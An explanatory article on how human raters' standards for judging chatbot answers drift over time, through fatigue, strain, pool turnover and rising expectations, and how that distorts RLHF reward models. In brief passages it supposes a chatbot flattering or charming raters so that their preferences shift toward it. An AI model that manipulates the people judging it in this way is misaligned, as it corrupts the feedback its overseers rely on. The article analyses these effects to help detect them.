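# Drift in human raters' standards that the rated AI did not cause

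## What it means for raters' standards to drift independently of the AI

Developers of chatbots and other AI systems rely heavily on people's judgments of the systems' answers, both to train the systems and to measure how good they are. The people who judge are called raters, or annotators or labelers in much of the literature. A rater's standard is what the rater requires of an answer before approving it and how the rater weighs its qualities, such as accuracy against warmth. A verdict depends on both the answer and the standard, so it can change because the standard has changed, even if the answer hasn't. Drift is a change over time in the verdicts that the same answers would receive.

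Raters' standards drift independently of the AI when something other than the rated system changes them. The drift is not independent if the system causes it, for example by flattering people every day until they get used to flattery and start to miss it elsewhere. Raters tire, and someone at the end of a long shift, or after months of distressing material, may judge differently than they did at the start. The pool of raters turns over, so September's ratings come from partly different people than March's. Social norms shift, which changes what people find rude, biased or improper. And as AI in general improves, people come to expect more of any one system. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists "annotator drift" among the common sources of error in data about human preferences.

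### From verdicts to a training signal

The usual method for training on human verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A rater reads a prompt and two answers, then marks which answer is better, often on a scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that professional workforces produce this data for the most popular language models, and that vendors deliver it in weekly batches over a contract that might last six weeks. Some products also collect a thumbs up or thumbs down from ordinary users, and some projects ask for a score from 1 to 5. Developers commonly train on the comparisons and keep the scores as supplementary data.

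The developer then trains a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, so that its numbers predict the raters' choices. The link between number and choice is usually a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

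Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give A a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives it about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. For each recorded choice, training adjusts the reward model to reduce $-\log \sigma(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})$, which is small when the model scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one and large when it scores the rejected answer higher.

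The last step trains the policy, which is the model that will talk to users. The policy writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. Raters don't read most of these answers. The reward model stands in for them, and its scores reflect the standards they had during the weeks when they did their judging.

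The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that, for a given pair of answers, the probability of preferring one to the other is the same whenever the judging takes place. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption by giving each score a time index, so that the probability of preferring A to B at time $t$ becomes $\sigma(s_A(t) - s_B(t))$. The paper lists new information, changes in the demographics of the people asked, and social influence as reasons the scores might move. A method without the time index treats such movement as noise in the labels.

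Noise and drift behave differently, though. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain this difference using one possible influence, the rater's state of mind. If some raters are having a bad day and others a good one, and the effects scatter around a stable tendency, they average out as the dataset grows. If a whole workforce spends months under the same strain, and that strain pushes verdicts in one direction, more data does not help, because the reward model fits the shifted average. They present this as a hypothesis to test and do not claim that it has happened in any particular deployed model.

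Drift is a shift in a rater's tendency, visible only across many verdicts, so it presupposes that the rater had a tendency to begin with. Some verdicts may express no standard at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people who were asked the same political question months apart often gave answers with little relation to each other. They see signs of something similar in preference data. When they filtered out highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A person who answers at random in January and again in June will reverse many verdicts without any drift in standards. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably do have a real tendency in many ordinary comparisons, where one answer is clearly better. Their doubts concern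 value-laden questions such as political neutrality or emotional support.

### Absolute and relative judgments

A relative judgment picks the better of two answers. An absolute judgment is a verdict on an answer by itself, such as "acceptable" or four stars. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, a study of votes on the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, set out a simple model that contains both. A rater perceives the two answers as having quality $q_A$ and $q_B$, and holds an acceptance threshold $r$, the quality below which the rater rejects an answer. The rater rejects both answers when

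$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

and otherwise picks the one with the higher quality. Let $r$ depend on time, and the model describes a moving standard. Suppose a rater puts answer A at 6 and answer B at 4. With a threshold of 5 the rater picks A. If the threshold later rises to 7, the same rater turns both answers down. Asked simply which is better, the rater would still choose A on either date.

The Bradley–Terry formula has a matching property. Lambert notes that only differences between scores matter, so that adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. Subtracting one does nothing either. If raters become harsher by an amount $c$ toward every answer alike, then

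$$\sigma\big((s_A - c) - (s_B - c)\big) = \sigma(s_A - s_B)$$

and the comparisons come out as before. A reward model that a developer trains purely on pairwise choices has no way of registering that the bar has gone up across the board. A thumbs-down rate registers it at once. So would a dataset in which the developer has manufactured comparisons out of separate ratings: if raters scored A in January and B in June, after the bar rose, A may come out ahead only because it met the milder judges.

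A comparison model can also include absolute information about quality. Chatbot Arena lets voters declare both answers bad, and *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses those votes in a variant of Bradley–Terry. It adds an imaginary "bad" model with a score of zero and sets the probability of a "both bad" vote at $1/(1 + e^{s_A} + e^{s_B})$. Two models that each score 2 would get that vote about 6% of the time. If both scored 1, they would get it about 16% of the time, whereas the plain formula would show an even contest in both cases. The scores therefore reflect absolute quality as well as rank. But the zero point is whatever voters regard as bad, so if their idea of bad changes, every score shifts.

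Two things complicate the distinction between a drifting threshold and a stable ranking. First, a higher threshold changes which comparisons end in a choice. If the weaker model tended to win the comparisons that drop out, the stronger model's share of the remaining choices goes up, although nobody's preference has changed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, but predict stable rankings because raters can choose between two answers in view without remembering a reference point. Second, perceived quality depends on how closely raters look. A rater who begins to check facts will reject more answers even with an unchanged threshold, and a "both bad" vote doesn't show whether the threshold or the checking changed. Closer checking can also reverse a choice, when the more fluent answer turns out to be the wrong one.

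### A moving bar and moving weights

In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert points out that a reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length into one number. Raters also compress qualities into one verdict, but not all in the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater's criterion weights are how much each quality counts in that rater's overall verdict, and these weights can drift too.

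Suppose answer A scores 8 for accuracy and 3 for warmth, while answer B scores 5 for accuracy and 7 for warmth. A rater who weights accuracy at 0.7 and warmth at 0.3 gives A 6.5 overall and B 5.6, and so prefers A. If the weights later shift to 0.4 and 0.6, A drops to 5.0, B rises to 6.2, and the rater prefers B. With an acceptance threshold of 6 throughout, the rater accepts one of the two answers each time, so counting "both bad" votes would not reveal the change.

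Pairwise choices and rejection rates can each miss a change that the other catches. Pairwise choices can miss a bar that rises evenly for all answers, while a rejection rate can miss a change in how much weight raters give to different qualities. For a reward model that learned from comparisons, changes in raters' weights are the greater threat because they alter the order of answers, which is what the model learned. Actual changes in standards often combine both. For example, a rater who starts to demand sources for factual claims has raised the bar, but only along one dimension, so answers with sources now beat answers without them.

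### Independent and induced drift

To say that the rated system did not cause a drift is to make a claim about a history that did not happen. Independent drift is the change in verdicts on fixed answers that would have occurred anyway, had the rated system behaved differently or had its developer never deployed it. Induced drift is the difference that raters' exposure to the system made. Write $V_0$ for the approval rate of a fixed set of answers at the start, $V_1$ for its approval rate later, and $V_1^*$ for what the later rate would have been without the system. Then

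$$V_1 - V_0 = \underbrace{(V_1^* - V_0)}_{\text{independent}} + \underbrace{(V_1 - V_1^*)}_{\text{induced}}$$

Formal models of AI influence on preferences use the same comparison. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) measure influence against how a person's preferences would have evolved if the system had taken no action.

Research on concept drift, a change over time in the process that generates a model's data, makes much the same distinction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) separates exogenous shifts, which come from outside a deployed model, from endogenous shifts, which result from its deployment. For example, an ageing population changes hospital data whether or not the hospital uses software to predict which patients will return. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) calls the two kinds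 of drift "intrinsic" and "performative", respectively, and says that a system may show both at once. RLHF complicates this because it involves two models. The reward model makes the predictions, but raters read the policy's answers, and their tastes might shift to match those answers.

Ordinary practice makes independent drift hard to distinguish from induced drift. Lambert reports that developers prefer to collect comparisons on answers from the current family of models because training works better that way. A rater may therefore read the rated system's answers all day, and grow tired over the same weeks that the system's manner becomes familiar. Fatigue is independent if any chatbot's answers would have been as tiring to read, but if raters are worn out because this chatbot writes at three times the necessary length, the chatbot is partly the cause. Some effects also depend on both fatigue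 and the system. If tired raters are easier to charm, for example, the extra approval they give because of it disappears once the system is taken away. That approval therefore counts as induced under the equation above, although rested raters would have resisted the charm.

Drift is hardest to classify when other AI systems raise raters' expectations. Someone who uses a better assistant from another company at home may begin to find the rated system's answers thin, though those answers have not changed. This drift is independent under the definition, since it would have happened whatever the rated system did, but it is not independent of AI in general. Whether to treat it as independent depends on the question being asked. A developer who wants to know whether its own product has deteriorated should treat the competitor's influence as external. Someone who asks whether AI as a whole is changing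 what people want should not, because they are studying the entire industry, including the competitor.

Even for a single developer, the amount of drift that counts as independent can depend on which alternative history is used for comparison. A very popular system, for example, may have spurred its rivals to improve. Raters' expectations today might be lower if the developer had never released it, but would probably be the same if the developer had only given it a drier tone. An analyst therefore has to say whether an estimate of independent drift assumes that the system was never deployed or that it behaved differently.

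### An approval rate that falls from 80% to 70%

A developer might ask raters each month to mark 1,000 of its chatbot's answers as acceptable or unacceptable. If the raters accept 800 in January and 700 in June, the drop could have at least four different explanations.

The answers may have got worse. Suppose the threshold for acceptance is 5 on a ten-point scale of perceived quality, and 100 of the answers accepted in January were between 5 and 6. An update that lowers every answer by one point would push those 100 below the threshold. Or the prompts may have got harder. If raters accept 90% of answers to easy prompts and 50% of answers to hard ones, they will accept 80% overall when there are three easy prompts for every hard one, and 70% when there are equal numbers of each, with no change in the chatbot or in any rater's standard.

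A change in the mix of raters can also lower the approval rate. Suppose lenient raters accept 90% of answers and severe raters accept 60%. If the pool goes from two-thirds lenient to two-thirds severe, the overall rate falls from 80% to 70%, even though no rater's standard has changed. Finally, the same raters may have become stricter and raised their threshold from 5 to 6, so that the chatbot again loses approval for the 100 answers in between. In the threshold model, a verdict depends only on the gap between an answer's quality and the rater's threshold. Lowering every answer's quality by one point therefore produces the same verdicts as raising the threshold by one point, and the approval rate alone can't show which of the two happened.

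Other data will. The most useful are verdicts on anchor items, fixed prompts with fixed answers that raters judge again in each period. Suppose the developer saved a fair sample of January's prompts and answers, of which raters accepted 80% at the time. Suppose it also kept track of who rated what, and in June had raters choose, without knowing which was which, between the January chatbot's answers and the June chatbot's answers to the same prompts. In the pure cases the results would look like this:

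| What changed | Anchor items, whole June pool | Anchor items, raters present in both months | January's answers against June's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse answers | 80% | Same as in January | January's win more often |
| Harder prompts | 80% | Same as in January | About even |
| New raters | 70% | Same as in January | About even |
| Stricter raters | 70% | Lower than in January | About even |

If prompts had become harder, a breakdown by difficulty would confirm it, because approval would hold steady among easy prompts and among hard ones while the mix between them changed. Simulation gives some support to the general idea that drifts with different causes show up differently in the data. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) generated artificial data streams with drifts of known origin and found that a change in the quantity to be predicted can reduce a model's accuracy while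 the inputs look unchanged. A developer who monitors only the prompts would therefore not notice that raters had become stricter.

Several causes usually affect approval at once, and their effects can cancel out. If better answers alone would have raised approval from 80% to 88%, but stricter standards lowered it by eight points, the monthly report would show 80% both times. Approval of the anchor items would still have fallen. A steady approval rate therefore doesn't by itself show that raters' standards stayed the same, just as a falling rate doesn't by itself show that the chatbot got worse.

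The last row of the table does not establish that stricter raters drifted independently either. They may have grown stricter from fatigue or from using better AI elsewhere, or because months with this chatbot taught them to spot its habitual mistakes. Approval of the anchor items fell from 80% to 70%. Suppose it would have fallen to 74% without the chatbot's release. Then six of the ten points are independent drift and four are induced. The 74% can't be measured from these raters' anchor scores, so it has to be estimated another way, for example from comparable raters who have never used the chatbot.

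## Fatigue, strain and working conditions

Estimating what raters would have done without the rated AI requires some idea of how other influences change their verdicts. Among these influences, the rater's attention, mood and energy change fastest.

### How a rater's state changes verdicts

A tired rater may read less of an answer, and so judge its quality differently even if their acceptance threshold hasn't changed. They may miss a mistake in the final paragraph and give more weight to a confident opening.

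Fresh raters skip text too. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people compare ten pairs of chatbot answers each, with the text blurred until the mouse passed over it so that the researchers could record what people read before choosing. Participants lingered on about 55% of the words in the answers. The words they skipped clustered toward the end, especially in the answer they went on to reject. Ten pairs is a short session, so the result is a baseline for measuring fatigue, not evidence of it. Raters who agreed with each other had read about as much as raters who disagreed (58% of the words against 57%). A developer therefore can't count on disagreement to reveal that raters have stopped finishing answers, since two people who miss the same late mistake will agree.

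Raters can also save effort by repeating their last verdict or by judging by one obvious feature, such as length. Relying on one feature shifts nearly all the criterion weight onto it. Something similar may have happened in a study of kidney allocation, where people's decisions became simpler over time.

Lower tolerance shifts a rater's threshold, but the direction depends on the task. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) studied people labeling misogynistic tweets. One participant described days of thinking "I hate how sensitive the whole world is today" and choosing "non-hate speech" as a result. Irritation made this rater more lenient, but it might well make a teacher mark harder. Another participant had to leave the computer every 30 minutes or so when labeling hate speech, but would "just keep going" on other tasks.

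Some changes within a session come from learning rather than fatigue. In *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018), annotators sped up over roughly their first 25 tweets as they got used to the task. The researchers discarded everything after the 50th tweet, partly to keep fatigue out of the data. A comparison of early and late work mixes the effects of learning and fatigue unless it excludes those first items.

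### Three students and 3,565 tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) follows a labeling project over about ten weeks. Three undergraduates labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They began with 65 training tweets and then worked through seven batches of 500. Their agreement, measured with Randolph's kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the last, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random labeling would produce. With five labels, this means that two annotators gave a tweet the same label about 94% of the time at first and about 68% at the end.

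The annotators increasingly gave the same label to consecutive items. The mean run of identical labels rose from about 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, which means the chance that a label matched the one before it rose from roughly 30% to between 41% and 47%. Runs of five or more became more common from the fifth batch on, when agreement fell most steeply. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this repetition as labeling on autopilot.

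The sample is tiny, and the rise was consistent for only two of the three annotators. Longer runs of the same label also do not prove inattention. About 42% of the tweets in the final dataset are negative and 43% neutral. A perfectly careful annotator who saw these tweets in random order would repeat the previous label 38% of the time, for a mean run of 1.6. If the later batches happened to contain more neutral tweets, runs would lengthen even if the annotators stayed alert.

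Rushing doesn't seem to explain the fall in agreement. The median time between labels dropped from about 20 seconds to under 9, but the largest speed-up came while agreement was still high, and annotators spent about as long on tweets they agreed about as on tweets they disputed. The best predictor of agreement was how close together the three annotators judged a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three judged it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who judge at the same time share a context and have similar energy levels. They link the widening gaps in later batches to university deadlines and tests. Agreement of 0.98 might also mean that the students sometimes sat together and talked, which software that hides labels would not prevent. Because the gaps, deadlines and long runs coincided, the study can't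 separate fatigue from scheduling.

The study also doesn't measure drift directly, because nobody labeled the early tweets again at the end. The fall in agreement shows that the three annotators' labels diverged. If all three had become harsher together, kappa might have stayed at 0.92.

### Individual sessions in CIFAR-10H

A single rater's decline is easier to see when the task has right answers. For the CIFAR-10H dataset, 2,571 crowd workers sorted small photographs into ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Each worker labeled 200 images in a row, with ten attention checks mixed in. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) compared each worker's accuracy on the first 100 images with their accuracy on the last 100. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for 18 workers, nine of whom had passed the attention checks. Other workers stayed accurate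 on the same images, so harder images were not the cause.

The individual records differ considerably. Annotator 454 was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply, passing only six of the ten checks overall. Annotator 1004 passed nine checks but fell to about 15% accuracy around images 100 to 120, barely better than guessing among ten classes, before recovering completely. Annotator 54 improved at first, stayed close to perfect for most of the session, then slipped and partly recovered.

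Mou and colleagues picked these three because their curves were distinct, and they aren't typical. The 18 workers make up 0.7% of the total, and average accuracy across the dataset was 94.9%. Large declines were rare in a session of 200 easy images, but that is little evidence of what would happen over an eight-hour day of reading long answers. The errors are also lapses of attention more than changes of standard, since the workers' idea of what counts as a cat didn't change at image 120. But a preference rater who lapsed like annotator 454 would be much harder to catch, because most comparisons have no answer key.

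Mou and colleagues cite medical evidence that comes closer to showing a change of standard. In a workshop where 197 radiologists read mammograms, specificity, the share of healthy cases that readers correctly clear, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The additional errors were all false alarms. Specificity alone can't show whether the radiologists lowered their threshold for suspicion or became worse at telling healthy cases from diseased ones.

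### Grading and essay marking

Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, analyzed grading at a large public university that uses Canvas, an online system for handing in and marking work. After controlling for the grader, the assignment and student characteristics, including past grades, they found that work graded later received lower scores and more negative, less polite comments. Georgetown University's *Unintended consequences of order of grading* puts the difference between work graded early and work graded late at 3 to 4 points out of 100.

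Canvas lists students by surname, and graders who followed that order gave lower grades to students at the end of the alphabet. Some graders worked from Z to A instead, and they gave lower grades to students at the start. This reversal makes grading order the likely cause, but it doesn't explain why order matters. Graders may tire, get better at spotting mistakes, or compare each piece of work with the ones before it. Pei and colleagues found more regrade requests for work graded later, which they take as a sign that grading quality fell. This evidence is weaker than the reversal, because lower grades would probably draw more complaints even if they were fair.

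Smaller studies suggest the same pattern but do not establish its cause. Mahshanian and Shahnazari (2020) found that essay raters wrote the most comments on the first four essays and the fewest on the last four, and attributed differences in scores across the sequence to fatigue. In data labeling, Beck, Eckman and colleagues found in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* that annotators' judgments also changed with the order in which they saw items.

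Studies over longer periods have mostly found little or no drift. Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018), in *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, studied 221 teachers who marked 38,910 essays for Slovenia's school-leaving exam over five years. They found no discernible drift in raters' bias or reliability as the teachers gained years of marking experience. The earlier studies they review, most of which covered only three to seven days, had mixed results. One found no drift, for example, and another found a shift toward severity too small to matter in practice. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, a summary of research published in 2019 by the scoring company Measurement Inc., reports slightly rising severity on some essay traits and moderately rising leniency on others. The cumulative effect on students'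 results was less than one point on scales spanning hundreds of points.

The Slovenian result is limited because Zupanc and Štrumbelj's model separates harsh raters from weak essays by assuming that all the raters' biases add up to zero. The model can detect a teacher who becomes harsher than colleagues, but if every teacher became harsher by the same amount, it would attribute the lower scores to worse essays. The workload was also light, with a typical teacher marking about 80 to 110 essays a year after compulsory training.

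The Canvas finding is compatible with the null results, because a grader who becomes harsher through each pile of work but starts afresh with the next will show no trend over the years. This drift does little harm to AI ratings if the answers arrive in random order. It does more harm if a developer always puts one model's answers at the end of the queue, because raters then judge that model's answers most harshly, much as graders did with students whose surnames came late in the alphabet.

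### Why a shared shift survives averaging

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk put the rater's state into the Bradley–Terry formula. Let $s$ be the state a rater is in, and let $r(A \mid s)$ be the score that a rater in that state implicitly gives answer A. The probability of preferring A to B then depends on the state:

$$p_s(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A \mid s) - r(B \mid s)\big)$$

The reward model learns from a dataset that mixes verdicts from many states. What it fits is the average over the distribution $S$ of states in the workforce:

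$$\bar{p}(A \succ B) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim S}\big[p_s(A \succ B)\big]$$

In the simplest case, raters are either in their ordinary state, where they prefer A with probability $p_0$, or under strain, where the probability is $p_0 + \delta$. If a fraction $f$ of the verdicts come from strained raters, the average is

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

Suppose rested raters choose a warm answer over a drier one half the time, strain raises that rate by 15 percentage points, and a fifth of verdicts come from strained raters. The warm answer then wins 53% of the time. With 100 verdicts, random error of about five points would hide the three-point difference. With 10,000, the error shrinks to about half a point, but the estimate converges on 53% rather than the 50% that rested raters would give. If strain instead pushed half of the strained raters toward the warm answer and the other half equally far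 away from it, the average would stay at 50%.

Checks on agreement between raters don't catch a shift in standards caused by strain. If two raters judge independently and each prefers A to B with probability $p$, they agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If strain moves $p$ from 0.7 to 0.8 for every rater, agreement rises from 58% to 68%, so the strained workforce looks more reliable than the rested one. If strain moves $p$ from 0.6 to 0.4, agreement stays at 52%, even though most judgments now favor B. And if only some raters have stayed rested, a rule that removes raters who often disagree with their colleagues could remove the ones whose standards have not moved.

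Raters who share a vendor, a schedule and exposure to upsetting prompts may also give correlated verdicts. Correlation doesn't enlarge the average shift in this model, but it makes a dataset less informative than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of raters by $1 + (n-1)\rho$, where $n$ is the size of each group and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a workforce of 1,000 provides about as much information as 48 independent raters, so an analyst who assumed all 1,000 were independent would be far too confident in the result.

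Training can then magnify the shift. Moving the preference for the warm answer from 50% to 53% widens the gap between the two answers' reward scores by about 0.12. In the ideal solution to the reinforcement learning problem, this multiplies the odds of producing the warm answer over the dry one by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

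### From hypothesis to audit

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's inputs are all illustrative. They propose a way to audit their hypothesis, but they have not measured how many preference verdicts come from strained raters, how much strain changes those verdicts, or how strongly raters' states are correlated. The evidence they cite of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, where workers have faced violent material, high quotas and little support. Such strain could affect preference data if the same people move between moderation and ranking, or if raters rank answers to prompts about abuse or self-harm. Much of that exposure would be the same whichever chatbot wrote the answers.

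One prediction is that sustained distress leads raters to favor answers that acknowledge emotion immediately and validate it without conditions. The most direct test would be to check whether this preference grows as a rater sees more distressing content over time, which requires logs that only developers and their vendors hold. With rater identities and timestamps, an analyst could also look for drift within sessions and for changes that affect many raters at once. The hypothesis would lose support if verdicts stayed stable after the analyst accounted for prompt topic, model version and changes to the instructions.

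Task layout is another factor to control for. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues had annotators label the same tweets under five layouts, one of which reversed the order of the questions about hate speech and offensive language. They found that the layout affected the performance of models trained on the labels. A vendor that redesigned its rating screen mid-project could therefore change what a reward model learns, even if raters were no more tired.

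Because outsiders can only examine the finished models, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose testing them with 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests for information and borderline safety cases, and collecting at least five answers to each prompt from every model. The audit would measure features such as how early validation appears and how much of it there is relative to practical advice. If their hypothesis is right, the pattern should be strong on distressing prompts and slight on neutral ones. Even a clear pattern would not show that strained raters caused it, because the company might have wanted a chatbot that comforts people. Establishing the cause would take data on the raters or a controlled experiment, such as one comparing their verdicts under neutral and stressful conditions. A test that is gentler on raters would repeat earlier comparisons late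 in a shift without telling them.

Developers usually check a reward model by testing how well it predicts human verdicts kept out of training. If those verdicts come from the same strained workforce that produced the training data, a reward model that has learned the effects of strain will score better, so this check would not reveal the problem.

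## Turnover in the pool of raters

A developer could relieve a strained workforce by hiring new raters, but newcomers bring standards of their own. Average approval can then move although nobody has changed their mind. Suppose one group of raters approves a fixed set of answers 90% of the time and another group approves them 70% of the time. If the first group supplies 80% of the verdicts, overall approval is

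$$0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 70\% = 86\%$$

If the first group's share falls to 40%, approval becomes

$$0.4 \times 90\% + 0.6 \times 70\% = 78\%$$

With two groups, the change in overall approval is the shift in shares (40 points) multiplied by the gap between the groups' approval rates (20 points), or eight points. Turnover therefore causes no drift if the newcomers judge like the people they replace, even if the whole pool leaves. It can also hide a change in individual raters' standards. If every rater had become eight points more lenient while the shares shifted, overall approval would still be 86%.

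The mix of raters depends on the share of verdicts each rater gives, so a vendor can change it by sending more of the work to the fastest raters, even if it keeps the same people.

### Three reviewers and an AI interviewer

In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) found this effect in the evaluation of Zara, an AI agent that conducts live job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. From March to August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches. Their rubric had nine families of criteria, including latency, conversation structure and whether the video froze.

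A recording's batch explained 1.4% of the variance in scores. Adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. The batch effects include everything that changed from one fortnight to the next, such as the agent and the mix of candidates. The reviewer's identity therefore predicted a score much better than the time of the interview did. Most of the remaining variance was between individual interviews.

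Reviewer A worked on every batch, almost alone until reviewer B joined on 21 May and took on roughly half of each one. B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below A's on the same batches. The agent was improving, but B's arrival hid this in the raw average, which rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, compared with 0.102 after adjustment for the reviewers. By 10 August, B was scoring 43% of the batch, so the change of reviewers had lowered the average by 0.34 standard deviations (43% of 0.79) since early May. The adjusted score had risen by 0.48 over the same period.

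B was more severe than A about some things but not others. B scored latency 1.40 standard deviations lower than A did, but conversation structure only 0.13 lower, and the two agreed about frozen video. They differed most where raters must judge degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and least where they record an event. B also flagged critical failures 2.2 percentage points less often than A on the same batches, and gave about the same overall impressions on a ten-point scale. Adding 0.79 to all of B's scores would therefore leave the latency scores too low and make the conversation structure scores too high, which could lead a firm that repairs whatever scores worst to repair the wrong thing.

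The 16.2% mainly reflects a difference between two people, because Reviewer C scored only 47 of the recordings. Another pair might have agreed more closely, so it is not a general estimate of how much raters matter. The gap between A and B also varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across the nine batches they shared, more than chance would explain. Zhang and Esposito could estimate the gap only because the reviewers' assignments overlapped. As with the Slovenian teachers, the adjustment can't detect a shift that both reviewers shared.

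### Why pools change abruptly

AI developers often buy rating work through intermediaries. Some are outsourcing firms with their own employees, and others are platforms that pay independent contractors by the task. The Dutch research center SOMO counted almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labeling (cited in Arends, 2026, *How AI’s Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*). Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 of them.

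Clients can usually leave at short notice. The data company Innodata describes its project work as "primarily at-will" in a quarterly report, according to Protos' *AI stock Innodata crashes 25% on job cuts, lost contract* (2026). Two customers supplied about 70% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026. When a company depends on so few clients, one client's decision can disband a large group of raters in a day.

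Innodata appears to have dismissed many raters at once on 26 October 2026. Business Today's *They logged in for a normal Monday* reports that the company dismissed nearly 550 employees in India, and employees said that it also dismissed raters in the Philippines. A termination email cited a "ramp-down of the business assignment". Ten days later, Innodata (2026) confirmed in its results that a program at a large customer was winding down, and said it expected new programs to replace it early the next year. The new programs may well employ different people.

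Meta has ended or paused several such arrangements. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports that in November 2025 the contractor platform Mercor closed a Meta project that had employed more than 5,000 people at its peak, then offered them a similar project at lower pay. It also reports that some of these contractors had been ranking models' answers, the kind of judgment that reward models learn from. Anyone who refused the pay cut left the pool, and those with better-paid alternatives were probably more likely to refuse.

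In April 2026 Meta paused its work with Mercor after a security breach (TechRepublic, *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, 2026). That month the outsourcing firm Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 workers in Nairobi because Meta was ending a contract (TechCabal, *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*, 2026). By November Sama was liquidating (Perrigo, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026). Sama's work for Meta included labeling data for smart glasses, so its closure shows how suddenly a workforce can disappear, but it doesn't show that a chatbot lost its raters.

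Pools can also grow suddenly. A contractor whom bianet calls Victoria described a project at a leading AI lab whose workforce tripled soon after Victoria joined. If everyone stayed, newcomers would have made up two-thirds of the pool. Tasks disappeared within seconds of being posted, so the work went to whoever claimed it fastest. The rubrics also kept shifting, so a change in verdicts could have come from new people or new instructions.

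Other changes are deliberate. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale AI, a large labeling company, and relying more on suppliers such as Mercor, which finds experts to help develop models. Scale had been moving from mass labeling toward better-paid contractors with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees. In September, Elon Musk's company xAI told staff that it no longer needed most of its "generalist AI tutor positions". The annotation team's Slack channel fell from more than 1,500 members to just above 1,000 in an afternoon, according to The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025). The company had added about 700 people to the team since February, as Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) notes, and it now planned to expand its specialist team tenfold.

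Replacing generalists with specialists gives the strongest reason to expect standards to change, because the company is choosing people for what they know. A doctor will probably reject a fluent answer with a wrong dose that a generalist would approve. These news reports show that pools change quickly, but none compares the verdicts of departing and arriving raters, so we can't tell from them how far standards move as a result.

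New raters may at first judge differently from experienced raters with similar tastes because they are still learning the task. In a survey of 160 US data workers for the Communications Workers of America report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, 87% said they regularly receive tasks they aren't adequately trained for.

When each batch of answers has its own raters, a developer needs more ratings to tell two models apart. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, using simulations based on ratings of 107,620 social media comments, which different groups of people had judged in batches of 20. They compared a simulated model that matched the human raters with one whose responses they had randomly altered 30% of the time. Detecting a significant difference in accuracy took 500 ratings when the simulation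 ignored the batches and 2,500 when it kept each batch with its own raters, though on some other measures the requirement only doubled. The extra ratings are needed because one person's verdicts are correlated. Pandita and colleagues add that standard evaluations often lack persistent rater identifiers, which a developer needs to trace who judged what from one batch to the next.

### Raters who hand their judgments to AI

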